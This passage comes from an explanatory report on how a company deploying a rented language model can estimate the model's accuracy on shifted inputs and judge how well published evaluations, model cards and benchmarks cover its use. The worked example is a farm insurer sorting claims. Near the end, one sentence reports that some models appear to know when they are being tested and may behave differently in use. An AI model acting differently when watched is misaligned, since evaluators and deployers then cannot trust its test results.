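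The size of a fall in average confidence is hard to interpret. On LifeEval, average confidence fell by 46 points when the actual chance of being right fell by 82. Wang and Zhang's results suggest that the relationship varies widely between models. Average confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so GPT-5-mini's stated confidence must have been at least 94% on CoQA and at most 75% on HotpotQA. That is a fall of at least 19 points, while its accuracy fell by 34, from 96% to 62%. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy fell by 56 points between the same datasets. If it was overconfident throughout, as its scores suggest, its average confidence fell by only about 7 points, from 98% to 91%. Its confidence would then have fallen less than GPT-5-mini's, although its accuracy fell more. An alarm could detect either fall in confidence given enough claims.

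A change in the claims rules doesn't move average confidence, because the model stays as confident as before in its old answers. But the average can move when the claims haven't changed, if the provider has updated the model or the insurer has edited its prompt. To check for this, the insurer can send the same 200 old claims to the model every week. If confidence falls on those too, the model or the prompt has probably changed. If it falls only on new claims, the insurer should label a random sample of them to find out whether the model is making more errors.

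## Experiments in predicting accuracy on a new task

A fall in average confidence can warn the insurer that something has changed, but it doesn't show how many claims the model now gets wrong. Some methods estimate that number from labelled old cases and unlabelled new ones. Others compare a task's demands with the model's record on public tests, so a deployer can try them before labelling any cases of its own. Researchers have tested the first kind mostly on image classifiers and the second on language models.

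### Average Thresholded Confidence

*Average Thresholded Confidence* (ATC), proposed by Garg and colleagues, counts low-confidence answers instead of averaging confidence. Suppose the model's accuracy on the insurer's old claims is 88%. The insurer finds the confidence threshold that 12% of those claims fall below, to match the 12% that the model got wrong. If 31% of new claims fall below the same threshold, the predicted accuracy is 69%. In symbols, the threshold $t$ and the estimated error are

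$$P_{\text{old}}\big(s(x) < t\big) = P_{\text{old}}\big(f(x) \neq y\big), \qquad \widehat{\text{error}}_{\text{new}} = P_{\text{new}}\big(s(x) < t\big),$$

where $s(x)$ is the model's highest answer probability or the negative entropy of its probabilities.

ATC works as long as the share of claims below the threshold stays equal to the share the model got wrong as the inputs change, even if they aren't the same claims. It therefore tolerates some poor calibration. If the model's confidence is always ten points too high, the threshold is also ten points higher, and the estimate stays the same.

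Garg and colleagues trained classifiers on one dataset and predicted their accuracy on changed versions of it. The table shows the average gap between predicted and true accuracy, in percentage points, for ATC and three alternatives. "New subgroups" means that the categories stay the same but their members change. For example, a classifier that learned "dog" from some breeds is tested on other breeds.

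| Test | Average confidence | Importance weighting | Agreement between two models | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural changes | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), added noise or blur | 11.9 | 10.2 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Online comments | 11.0 | 10.8 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| Living things, same subgroups | 10.5 | 11.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
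| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 27.0 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Non-living things, new subgroups | 29.9 | 31.5 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC was the most accurate method in every row, but its error was large for new subgroups. The insurer would face a similar change if its old claims were for cattle and maize and it began to cover beehives and fish ponds.

Garg and colleagues also analysed a toy problem with one reliable cue and one misleading cue. They proved that, with enough data, ATC estimates accuracy correctly when the misleading cue becomes more or less common. If the easiest inputs disappear, ATC can overestimate accuracy. Like other estimates made without new labels, it also misses changes in the claims rules.

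Later tests were less favourable to ATC. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found an average ATC error of about 12 points on natural changes to CIFAR-10, where Garg and colleagues had found about 3. On handwritten digits, ATC was off by 10 to 14 points, while plain average confidence was off by only 2. Li, Zhao and colleagues included models saved partway through training and used some networks that Garg and colleagues had not, which may explain part of the gap. ATC's accuracy evidently depends on the model as well as on the shift.

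Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compared 12 measures that need no new labels. ATC did well on CIFAR-10 and on corrupted ImageNet photographs, but less well with some models on bird species and on images with 3D changes. The best measures generally combined confidence with *dispersity*, which is how evenly a model spreads its predictions over the possible answers. A failing model may confidently put nearly everything in one category, which low dispersity can reveal. But after a drought, most claims do belong in the assessor queue, so low dispersity would be a false alarm. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that these combined measures may struggle when some categories are much more common than others. They judged each measure by how closely it tracked accuracy across datasets, so a deployer would need several labelled datasets to convert a score into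 a percentage accuracy.

With a rented model, the insurer would probably have to use the confidence the model states in its replies, which tends to be a multiple of five. If 8% of old claims have a confidence below 80% and 17% have one below 85%, then no threshold puts exactly 12% of claims below it. Averaging the confidence from several replies would give finer scores. But Garg and colleagues ran their text tests on DistilBERT, a small language model whose probabilities they could read, so those tests are weak evidence about how well ATC works with a chat model's stated confidence.

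### Importance weighting

Importance weighting can work without confidence scores. It adjusts the model's accuracy on old labelled claims to the new mix, as in the earlier calculation for English and Swahili claims. Counting claims by language is the simplest version. To take account of many features at once, the insurer can reuse the classifier from a two-sample test, which estimates the chance $c(x)$ that a claim came from the new batch. If the batches are the same size, the weight of an old claim is

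$$w(x) = \frac{c(x)}{1 - c(x)}.$$

An old claim gets a weight of 3 if the classifier gives it a 75% probability of being new, and a weight of 0.25 if that probability is 20%.

Large weights make the estimate less precise. Suppose the insurer has 100 labelled claims, 80 in English and 20 in Swahili, and new traffic is 30% English and 70% Swahili. Each English claim gets a weight of 0.375 and each Swahili claim 3.5. The usual formula for the effective sample size gives

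$$\frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{100^2}{256.25} \approx 39,$$

so the estimate is roughly as precise as one from 39 unweighted claims. If the old claims include none about beehives, no weighting can supply them.

The version in the table above weighted old examples only by the model's confidence, which may partly explain its poor results. Using more features helps only if the same recorded input still has the same correct answer. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) showed how a fault in a company's own data handling can break this assumption.

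Their example is a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will leave. They measured its performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is more informative than accuracy when few customers leave. When customers really became less active, importance weighting estimated F1 to within 0.01, while assuming no change gave an error of 0.12. They then simulated a software fault that recorded zero activity for half of the customers. This time importance weighting had an error of 0.16, compared with 0.09 from assuming no change. It did worse because it gave more weight to customers in the earlier data who were truly inactive and likely to leave, while many of the new customers recorded as inactive were still listening every day.

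Leest and colleagues propose reproducing the fault on the labelled old data. Suppose an update to the insurer's messaging software now cuts every message at 160 characters. The insurer can cut its old claims the same way, send them to the model again, and count the errors. It can then weight the results by features that the fault didn't affect, such as the farmer's region. The method needs only text access to the model and also shows how much accuracy a repair would recover.

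In the tests with missing data on the streaming service, this combined method's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3.0 points, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. The faults were simulated, and the main experiments assumed that the company had already identified each one. In a twelve-week demonstration, the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled from the week before. The fall was unrelated to the simulated faults, and its cause is unknown.

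### Agreement between models

Another approach is to train two copies of a model on the same data with different random settings, and use their rate of disagreement on new inputs as the estimated error rate:

$$\widehat{\text{error}}_{\text{new}} = P_{\text{new}}\big(f(x) \neq f'(x)\big).$$

Estimating error from how often two models disagree needs no labels beyond those used for training, but it relies on the models' probabilities staying calibrated on the new inputs. It fails when both models make the same mistakes. Suppose each model gets 20% of claims wrong, and on 15% of all claims they give the same wrong answer. Each model is then wrong alone on another 5%, so they disagree on 10% of claims. The estimated error is therefore 10%, half the true rate.

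This method had the largest average error of any in Li, Zhao and colleagues' comparison, at 14.9 points. It also requires training a second copy of the model, which an insurer can't do with a rented one. The insurer could instead compare two models from different companies, or two answers from the same model, but these may share mistakes too, as repeated answers did on hard questions in Hayes and colleagues' tests.

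Li, Zhao and colleagues propose *Fused Reference Alignment Prediction* (FRAP), which uses a second, general model with different training. For an image classifier, they used CLIP or SigLIP, which match pictures with descriptions. FRAP first rescales the general model's probabilities to resemble the classifier's on the new images. It then averages the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model, and scores how well the classifier's prediction fits this average. Finally, it sets a threshold using labelled old images, as ATC does, and counts the new images that score below it.

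Across 18 tests, FRAP with CLIP had an average error of 6.5 points, compared with about 8.5 for ATC and 6.7 for the best earlier method. With SigLIP, the error was 7.3. When Li, Zhao and colleagues replaced the general model's predictions with random ones, the average error rose only to 8.1, slightly below ATC's. Much of FRAP's accuracy therefore seems to come from the rest of the procedure rather than the general model's knowledge. The tests cover only images, and only changes that keep the same categories. For text, the insurer could use a second language model as the reference, but it would first have to test whether that helps on its own claims.

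### Where the labelled cases could come from

In these experiments, the labelled "source" examples come from the same distribution as the classifier's training data. A deployer without access to that data can use ATC and importance weighting with any labelled sample on which it has measured the model, such as the insurer's few hundred old claims. The insurer should have staff check the labels, because the recorded decisions may include mistakes or follow outdated rules.

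Sample size still matters. With 400 old claims and an accuracy of 88%, the ATC threshold depends on the 48 claims with the lowest confidence, and the measured accuracy has a margin of error of about 3 points. With 100 claims, the margin is about 6 points. Public test questions with known answers are easy to get, but confidence may relate to accuracy quite differently on exam questions than on farmers' messages.

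An insurer might want to use the same model for a new service, such as drafting letters that explain why a claim was refused. It has no old cases of this kind, so it needs a way to estimate how well the model would do from the model's results on other tasks.

### Matching a task's demands with a model's abilities

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, describe tasks and models on the same scales. Their method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), rates each question on 18 demands, from 0 (none) to 5 or more (very high). Eleven are abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and identifying relevant information. Five cover areas of knowledge. The last two are how much material the question contains and how unusual the question is. A separate score measures how hard the answer is to guess, because multiple-choice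 questions are easier to get right by luck.

A written rubric gives examples for every level. A puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that another person has moved may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for arithmetic. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to base the levels on actual human results. According to the paper, each step up a scale is meant, as a rule of thumb, to reduce the share of people worldwide who could answer, dividing it by a constant factor.

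Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 public benchmarks. The 15 language models they tested on these questions included GPT-4o, OpenAI o1, several Llama models and small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. To keep demands on other scales from distorting this measure, the researchers calculated success at each level using only questions whose other demands were no higher than that level.

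Zhou and colleagues trained an *assessor*, a second model that estimates whether the first will succeed on a given question. Hayes and colleagues' Pinocchio is also an assessor, but it reads the model's answer, whereas ADeLe's assessor uses only the question. ADeLe's assessor is a random forest, a collection of decision trees whose predictions are averaged, and its only inputs are the 18 demand levels and the guessability score. Zhou and colleagues compared it with a random forest that used text embeddings and with a Llama model fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

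| Assessor's input | Familiar tasks | Withheld tasks | Withheld benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Question text, read by a fine-tuned Llama model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Text embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the demand-based assessor, a random forest, predicted no better than the fine-tuned Llama model, but it trained in 4 seconds on a laptop chip, while the Llama model took 300 hours on a graphics processor. The demand-based assessor did better on unfamiliar benchmarks, where the embedding assessor did slightly worse than guessing, probably because it had learned which subjects and styles went with hard questions in the old benchmarks, and these associations didn't hold in the new ones. The demand-based assessor also stayed fairly well calibrated on the withheld benchmarks, with an ECE of 0.037.

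The average combines very different results for different models. On withheld benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.826 for GPT-4o, 0.68 to 0.71 for the four distilled reasoning models, and 0.710 for OpenAI o1, down from 0.853 on familiar tasks. The method was weaker on the reasoning models, which resemble today's strongest models more closely than GPT-4o does.

### Why coverage limits the predictions

An assessor learns from questions with similar demands. If every training question that needs a lot of specialist knowledge also needs hard reasoning, the assessor can't separate their effects and has little basis for predicting accuracy on a task that needs one without the other. Zhou and colleagues report that many of their benchmarks barely overlap in their demands, so withholding one can remove a whole range of demands from the training data.

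Some demands are also nearly absent. Only about 300 questions involve understanding other minds, and few involve spatial reasoning. Hard questions are scarce too. Even at level 5, the best models had success rates well above 0%, so the assessor had few examples of the failures it was supposed to predict. Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that broader coverage could make predictions for new benchmarks as accurate as those for familiar tasks.

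For the letters that explain refusals, the insurer could proceed as follows:

1. Run the rented model on the public questions, or on a smaller selection that Zhou and colleagues found gives nearly the same ability profiles, and grade the answers.
2. Train a random forest to predict the model's successes from the demand levels.
3. Write a hundred or so realistic requests for letters, and have a language model rate them with the rubrics.
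4. Average the predicted chances of success.

The first step could take thousands of queries, but the insurer would need only text access to the model and no labelled letters. The questions and rubrics are public, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* is the place to start.

The result would still be rough. The benchmarks contain few questions that demand much verbal expression, which is most of what a letter requires. None of the 18 scales covers the language of the text, so a request in Swahili might get nearly the same ratings as its English translation even if the model is much worse at Swahili. The assessor also predicts success as the benchmarks define it, usually a correct final answer, while the insurer cares whether a farmer understands the letter.

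### Predictions from finer abilities

A narrower subject allows more detailed scales. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, divided mathematics into 35 abilities, such as algebra and multi-step problem solving, and tested 41 models on three benchmarks. They used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together from a record of who answered what correctly. For each ability $k$, their model computes

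$$x_k = q_k\,(a_k - d_k)\,r.$$

Here $q_k$ is 1 if the question requires the ability and 0 if it doesn't, $a_k$ is the model's level of that ability, $d_k$ is the question's difficulty, and $r$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A small neural network estimates the chance of success from these values.

Across the 41 models and the various tests, AUROCs ranged from 0.80 to 0.89 for new questions from the same benchmark and from 0.77 to 0.86 for questions from another one. The baselines scored 0.50, but they were weak comparisons because they either gave every question the same chance of success or guessed at random. The result is still impressive because the method uses so little information about a new question. It sets the difficulty to the same middle value every time, so two questions that need the same abilities get the same prediction even if one is far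 harder.

These figures aren't directly comparable with ADeLe's 0.75. Moving from one mathematics benchmark to another is a smaller change than moving to a new subject. On the other hand, Zhang, Gong and colleagues calculated each AUROC within one benchmark, whereas pooling easy and hard benchmarks can raise an AUROC, as it did with Pinocchio.

Coverage was a limit here too, because estimates were unreliable for abilities with fewer than 10 questions, and only 19 of the 35 abilities had more than 10 in all three benchmarks. The method also needs a new list of abilities for each subject. A language model did most of the labelling, but experts reviewed the whole list and checked a tenth of the labels. An insurer would have to repeat this work for insurance claims, then find test questions that require the same abilities and many models' results on those questions.

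### Newer models, agents and jobs

All 15 models in the 2025 ADeLe experiments are now old. A late-2026 model would probably answer most of the questions correctly, leaving even fewer failures for an assessor to learn from. Zhou and colleagues anticipated this and proposed extending the scales to level 10. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published a later version in *Nature*. Its supplement adds checks in which other language models rate the questions, as well as comparisons with other lists of abilities. Pinocchio's results on 2026 models show that an outside model can still predict a recent model's errors, but Pinocchio had the advantage of reading the answers.

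Agents are harder to describe by a list of demands because their success also depends on the *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) treats a coding agent's ability as the sum of contributions from its model and its scaffold. This method predicted the results of new model-scaffold combinations very well on two sets of programming tasks. It gave only a coarse first estimate of difficulty for a benchmark on which no agent had been tested. The method should therefore be more helpful to a deployer who changes agents on a familiar task than to one who gives a familiar agent a new task.

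Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) adapted the approach to whole jobs in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*. They profiled six AI systems on 18 capabilities, including kinds of memory, planning and social understanding, and asked 410 employees in six fields how important each capability was for their work. Rating actual pieces of work with the rubrics would have been more direct, but the researchers judged this impractical for most jobs because suitable collections of tasks don't exist. The insurer is better placed than most to do this because it has a log of messages.

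The suitability score doesn't show whether a system meets the level a task requires, because importance is different from difficulty. Reading may be the most important part of sorting claims and still be easy for the model, while the model fails at one rare calculation. The employees' answers also indicated much the same core capabilities across different activities, which limits how well the scores can separate promising uses from poor ones. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores to choose what to pilot and say that they don't replace a pilot.

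### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Access to the model | Labelled data | Main cost | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | A confidence score for every input | A few hundred old cases | One answer per new case | New subgroups, changed rules, coarse confidence scores |
| Importance weighting | Answers only | Old cases of every kind that now arrives | A small classifier | New kinds of case, changed rules, faults in data handling |
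| Reproducing a fault | Answers only | Old cases, plus records of what changed in the software | Rerunning old cases | Faults that nobody has noticed, changed rules |
| Agreement | Two separately trained copies | None beyond training data | Training a second model | Shared mistakes |
| FRAP | Probabilities for every possible answer | Old cases | Running a second, general model | Tasks on which the general model is weak; untested on text |
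| ADeLe assessor | Answers only | Public test questions with answers | Thousands of test queries | Missing combinations of demands, skills that no scale covers |
| Fine-grained abilities | Answers only | Results from many models on public questions | Building a list of abilities for each subject | Abilities with few test questions |

For an established use, a deployer can easily run both importance weighting and ATC, which rely on different signals. If importance weighting predicts 85% accuracy on the insurer's new claims and ATC predicts 69%, the model's confidence has fallen by more than the known change in the mix can explain. New kinds of claim are one possible reason. If both predict 85%, the insurer still can't rule out a change in which answers are correct.

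A small labelled sample is hard for any of these methods to beat. If a model's true accuracy is 70%, labelling about 30 random new cases estimates it with an average error of 6.5 points, the same as FRAP's across its 18 tests. Labelling 100 reduces the average error to under 4 points, smaller than ATC's in any of the four tests with new subgroups. The insurer's staff could probably sort 100 messages in an afternoon. Estimates without new labels are more useful when the right answers take a long time to arrive, as at the streaming service, which had to wait 37 days to learn whether its predictions were correct.

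## What published evaluations and documentation reveal about tested conditions

Labelling 100 new claims would show the insurer how well a rented model sorts them, but not whether the developer ever tested the model on anything similar. To find that out before it chooses a model or starts a new service, the insurer has to look at what developers and outside testers have published.

### What system cards contain

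A *model card* is a document in which a developer describes a model, its intended uses and its test results. A *system card* also covers the filters, tools and other software around the model. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, an older model, shows the kind of detail a customer can find.

| Condition | What OpenAI published for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Languages | Scores on general-knowledge exam questions translated into several languages, including Swahili |
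| Domains | Tests of health conversations, factual accuracy, and risks in biology and cybersecurity, among others |
| Users | Some test prompts chosen to resemble real ChatGPT conversations |
| Tools | Factual accuracy with and without web browsing; attacks hidden in material the model reads |
| Excluded uses | Usage policies for OpenAI's whole service, not for a particular model |
| Version tested | Names such as "gpt-5-thinking", not a dated version that customers can request |

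The Swahili exam scores are encouraging for the insurer, but they don't measure how well the model interprets a farmer's hurried message or whether it can apply a company's rules for sorting claims.

The last two rows come from *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), which examines how closely published evaluations match the models that customers use. Abraham and Bucknall found Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 more precise. It is over 200 pages long and states that Anthropic tested the final released version. For some dangerous abilities, however, Anthropic reports the highest score among several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but customers can't treat those scores as measurements of the model they use.

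Model cards for smaller models vary more. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found that only about 60% addressed out-of-scope uses. Even a clear exclusion may be unrelated to testing, since a developer can forbid weapons research for legal and ethical reasons.

### What audits of disclosure found

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and a middle group that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google averaged 36. The overall average had been 58 a year earlier, but the researchers had since changed the indicators and added companies, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean companies became more secretive. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, so a deployer may be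 able to get better documentation by choosing a different supplier.

One indicator was whether a company measures and discloses how much its test data overlap with its training data. None of the 13 companies did so adequately.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined individual test results instead of companies, collecting about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one setting needed to rerun the test was missing, even though ordinary tests needed only two, the temperature (which controls how random the output is) and the maximum output length. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The developers gave none of the required settings, and the outsiders gave 17% of them on average.

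Missing settings make it hard for the insurer to build on a published score. If it reruns a test with its own instructions and the model scores six points lower, the cause may be those instructions or a difference in the developer's settings. Such gaps are common even between professional testers. Reuel and colleagues found 181 measurements that more than one organisation had reported, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so this comparison wasn't possible.

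Documentation of the benchmarks was also sparse. Reuel and colleagues looked for 28 items of information, such as a benchmark's goals, intended uses and known limitations, and the median benchmark's documentation included about a tenth of them.

### Language as a test case

A deployer can easily specify which languages its users write in, so language coverage should be one of the simpler things to look up. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audited 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026. It scored each release out of 5, with one point each for disclosing the languages in the training data, reporting any multilingual benchmark, listing the languages tested, naming a method for detecting leaked test questions, and reporting what that method found. The average score was 1.87, with 2.47 for open-weight models and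 0.75 for closed ones. Eight releases reported no multilingual benchmark.

Only four of the 23 models had reported safety tests in several languages: Tiny Aya, Command A, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The number depends partly on the sample and on what counts as a safety test, since Abraham and Bucknall mention that xAI's card for Grok 4.1 includes multilingual tests of malicious use.

Uppadhyay and colleagues also examined 51 multilingual benchmarks containing 242 datasets. Swahili, like Hindi, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic, appears in at least 19 of these datasets. But across all languages, 56% of dataset-language pairs consist of material translated from English. A translated exam question tests whether a model understands formal Swahili, while a farmer may mix Swahili with English and use abbreviations and local crop names. Developers' reports rarely include benchmarks written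 for African languages from the start, such as AfroBench.

The number of languages in a developer's announcement can be misleading. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) audited 21 safety resources for Hausa, Swahili and French and found that broad claims of coverage often did not hold for individual languages.

A model can perform as well in untested conditions as in tested ones. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compared the safety of 14 models on 670 English prompts with their safety on the full set of 2,680 prompts in four languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores on both. The other 12 scored an average of 0.03 lower on the full set, on a scale from 0 to 1. A quarter of the full set is in English, so the average drop for the other three languages must be about 0.04. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was about 0.16. A model's results in one language are some evidence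 about its results in another, but the strength of that evidence varies considerably between models.

### Searching the test questions

Benchmark names and descriptions are often too vague to show whether a test covers a particular use. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, built a public search tool for the test questions themselves. The user describes a use in ordinary language, and the tool then works in three steps:

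1. A language model writes three made-up test questions for that use, in formats that benchmarks commonly employ.
2. An embedding model finds the most similar items among about 70,000 from more than 20 benchmark suites.
3. A language model removes items that are obviously unrelated.

The first step helps because test questions rarely name the skill they test. For example, a question about which person "she" refers to doesn't contain the words "pronoun resolution". A search takes about five seconds.

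Diddee and colleagues asked ten language-technology practitioners to judge the results, counting a relevant item as 1 and a partly relevant one as 0.5. For uses that practitioners had proposed, such as making charts for research, the average score was 0.70. The judges often disagreed about whether an item was relevant or only partly relevant, so a deployer would have to read the items and judge their relevance itself.

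The study also roughly compares public benchmarks with real use. Diddee and colleagues started from Clio, Anthropic's system for summarising what people use its models for, and had a language model write descriptions of broad skills, such as "creative writing", and specific applications, such as "tips for winter gardening". A language model judged 84% of the items retrieved for skills to be at least partly relevant, but only 56% of those for applications.

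The researchers also picked items at random, where the difference can't be explained by specific uses being harder to search for. About 40% of the random items were at least partly relevant to a given skill, and only 5% to a given application. A judge that finds 40% of random items relevant is lenient, so the 5% suggests that public benchmarks contain very little about many of the specific things people ask models to do. Outside testers have filled some of these gaps with benchmarks for particular fields.

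Changing one detail of a use case can also change coverage sharply. The table shows the share of retrieved items that the language model rated fully relevant when the researchers changed only the programming language or the type of story.

| Write a function in ... | Relevant | Write a story: ... | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 87% | fantasy | 76% |
| C++ | 74% | science fiction | 68% |
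| Rust | 48% | mystery | 65% |
| JavaScript | 35% | romance | 63% |
| Java | 29% | horror | 58% |
| Go | 10% | historical fiction | 52% |

These figures are shares of the top search results, not counts across the whole collection, but a plain keyword search showed the same trends. A company that writes its software in Go therefore can't assume that a high "coding" score applies to its use.

The insurer could search for "sorting short insurance claims from farmers", then repeat the search with "in Swahili" added, and read the top 20 results each time. If the second search returns only translated exam questions, the insurer has probably found a gap in these benchmarks. If it returns close matches, the insurer still has to check whether anyone has run those tests on the model it rents. This search matches tasks by content, whereas the demand profiles used to predict accuracy match them by the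 abilities they require.

### Why a matching benchmark can still mislead

Two tests with the same name can measure different things. Diddee and colleagues ranked eight models on a benchmark built for a particular use, then ranked them again on the items that BenchBrowser retrieved for that use. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

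Eight models form 28 pairs, so if the two rankings agree on 21 pairs and disagree on 7, tau is 0.5. Small sets of questions give unstable rankings anyway, so the researchers also calculated tau between the original benchmark's full ranking and rankings from small random samples of its questions. They subtracted the tau for the two rankings from the tau for the random samples to isolate the disagreement that sample size couldn't explain.

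The rankings agreed well for some uses but were partly reversed for others, even though human judges had found the retrieved items relevant on average. Models that ranked near the top on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism could rank near the bottom when completing passages on the same subject. Differences in format, scoring and how the test's creators defined a skill all contributed. A benchmark called "text classification" might similarly test whether a model recognises topics, while the insurer needs it to apply a policy.

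A model may also have trained on the test questions, a problem called *contamination*, which outsiders have to detect through indirect signs. Uppadhyay and colleagues used a method called STAMP, which compares a model's performance on the original questions with its performance on nine reworded versions. A model that does significantly better on the originals has probably seen them before. Across seven recent models, the test flagged 68% of model-language pairs for PAWS-X, an older paraphrase benchmark, and 46% for MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems. It flagged 0% to 2% for three newer knowledge benchmarks, MILU, INCLUDE and Global MMLU. At the significance level they used, chance alone could produce up to about 5%.

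The age of a benchmark is therefore a useful warning sign, but methods for detecting contamination are unreliable. Earlier studies based on overlapping text flagged all seven models they tested on FLORES, a translation benchmark, while STAMP flagged 1.2% of combinations. Another method asks a model to pick the original question from among altered copies. When Uppadhyay and colleagues changed only the benchmark's name in the prompts for 100 questions, one model's success rate changed by 23 percentage points. They warn that both this method and STAMP rely on a language model to reword the questions, so contamination may go unnoticed in low-resource languages that the model rewords badly.

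In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) found that 13.8% of 513 sampled questions from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, were on the web with their answers. On a separate sample of 100 questions, indirect wording lowered the average accuracy of six older models by 7 points. This second result deserves little weight because GPT-4o did slightly better on the indirect wording, and DeepSeek-R1 got only 29% of the original questions right. That score is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests a fault in the experiment.

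Even a clean and relevant benchmark usually produces an average, which can hide inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

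In every group, each of these five models succeeded at least once in four tries, so the failures came more from inconsistency than from a missing ability. This differs from the hard questions on which models repeated the same wrong answer. If the insurer's claims are easy for the model, asking several times and comparing the answers may catch many of its errors. The figures probably overstate how often models fail at easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues built the groups around questions that at least one model had got wrong. Errors in visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and these matter less for an insurer that sends only text.

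An average score also doesn't distinguish a small error from a disastrous one. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, asked ChatGPT Codex 5.2 to write a program for the same statistical task 20 times. Three programs failed to run. Eight did about as well as middle-ranking human entries in a 2016 competition. Five gave wildly wrong estimates, two of them off by more than 100 billion standard deviations. This was one task and an older model, but the same concern applies to the insurer, which loses the money if it pays a false claim but only delays a claim by a few days if it asks for unnecessary photographs.

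Some models also show signs of knowing that they are being tested, as Uppadhyay and colleagues note, so they may behave differently in use.

### Whether the served model is the tested one

Since a model can change after testing, a deployer also needs to know whether a published result describes the version now in service. Abraham and Bucknall checked nine companies that offer their own models through an API. All nine use dated or versioned names, and five document how a customer can request a fixed version. But none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request is the one in the published evaluation, so a customer has to trust the name that the API returns.

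A model can also change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for a succession of models over 19 months, with ten documented releases. The system can also vary by seller. Microsoft's Azure service adds content filters to OpenAI's models by default, so an insurer that rents GPT-5 there uses a somewhat different system from one that rents it from OpenAI. Hosts may also store a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save money, and only one of the seven hosts in the study, Together AI, disclosed this for each model.

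Exact verification is technically possible. Replicate, another host, identifies each version by a *content hash*, a code computed from its files. A deployer that records the hash when it tests a model can later confirm that it is using an identical copy.

Elsewhere, a deployer can look for changes statistically. Chauvin and colleagues needed token probabilities for their hourly monitoring, but a simpler check needs only the model's text output. Suppose that in March the insurer sends the same 200 labelled claims to the model twice on one day, and six answers differ between the runs because of randomness. In June it sends them again with the same prompt, and 18 answers differ from those in the first March run. If the model hadn't changed, a gap this large would occur only about once in 100 tries.

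The labels show whether the change matters. Suppose 13 of the 18 answers went from right to wrong, four went from wrong to right, and one moved between two wrong queues. Accuracy on these claims has fallen by 4.5 points. If the new version were really as accurate as the old one, the 17 changes that affected accuracy would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 is

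$$p = 2\sum_{k=13}^{17}\binom{17}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{17} \approx 0.05.$$

The insurer therefore has good evidence that the model changed but weaker evidence that it got worse. A check like this can still miss a change that affects only rare claims.

Contracts can restrict such tests. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies either explicitly limit benchmarking, as Cohere does, or forbid using the service to compete with them, in terms broad enough that they might cover benchmarking. An insurer testing a model on its own claims isn't building a rival model, but it should still read the terms, especially before publishing its results.

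### Limits that a user can check

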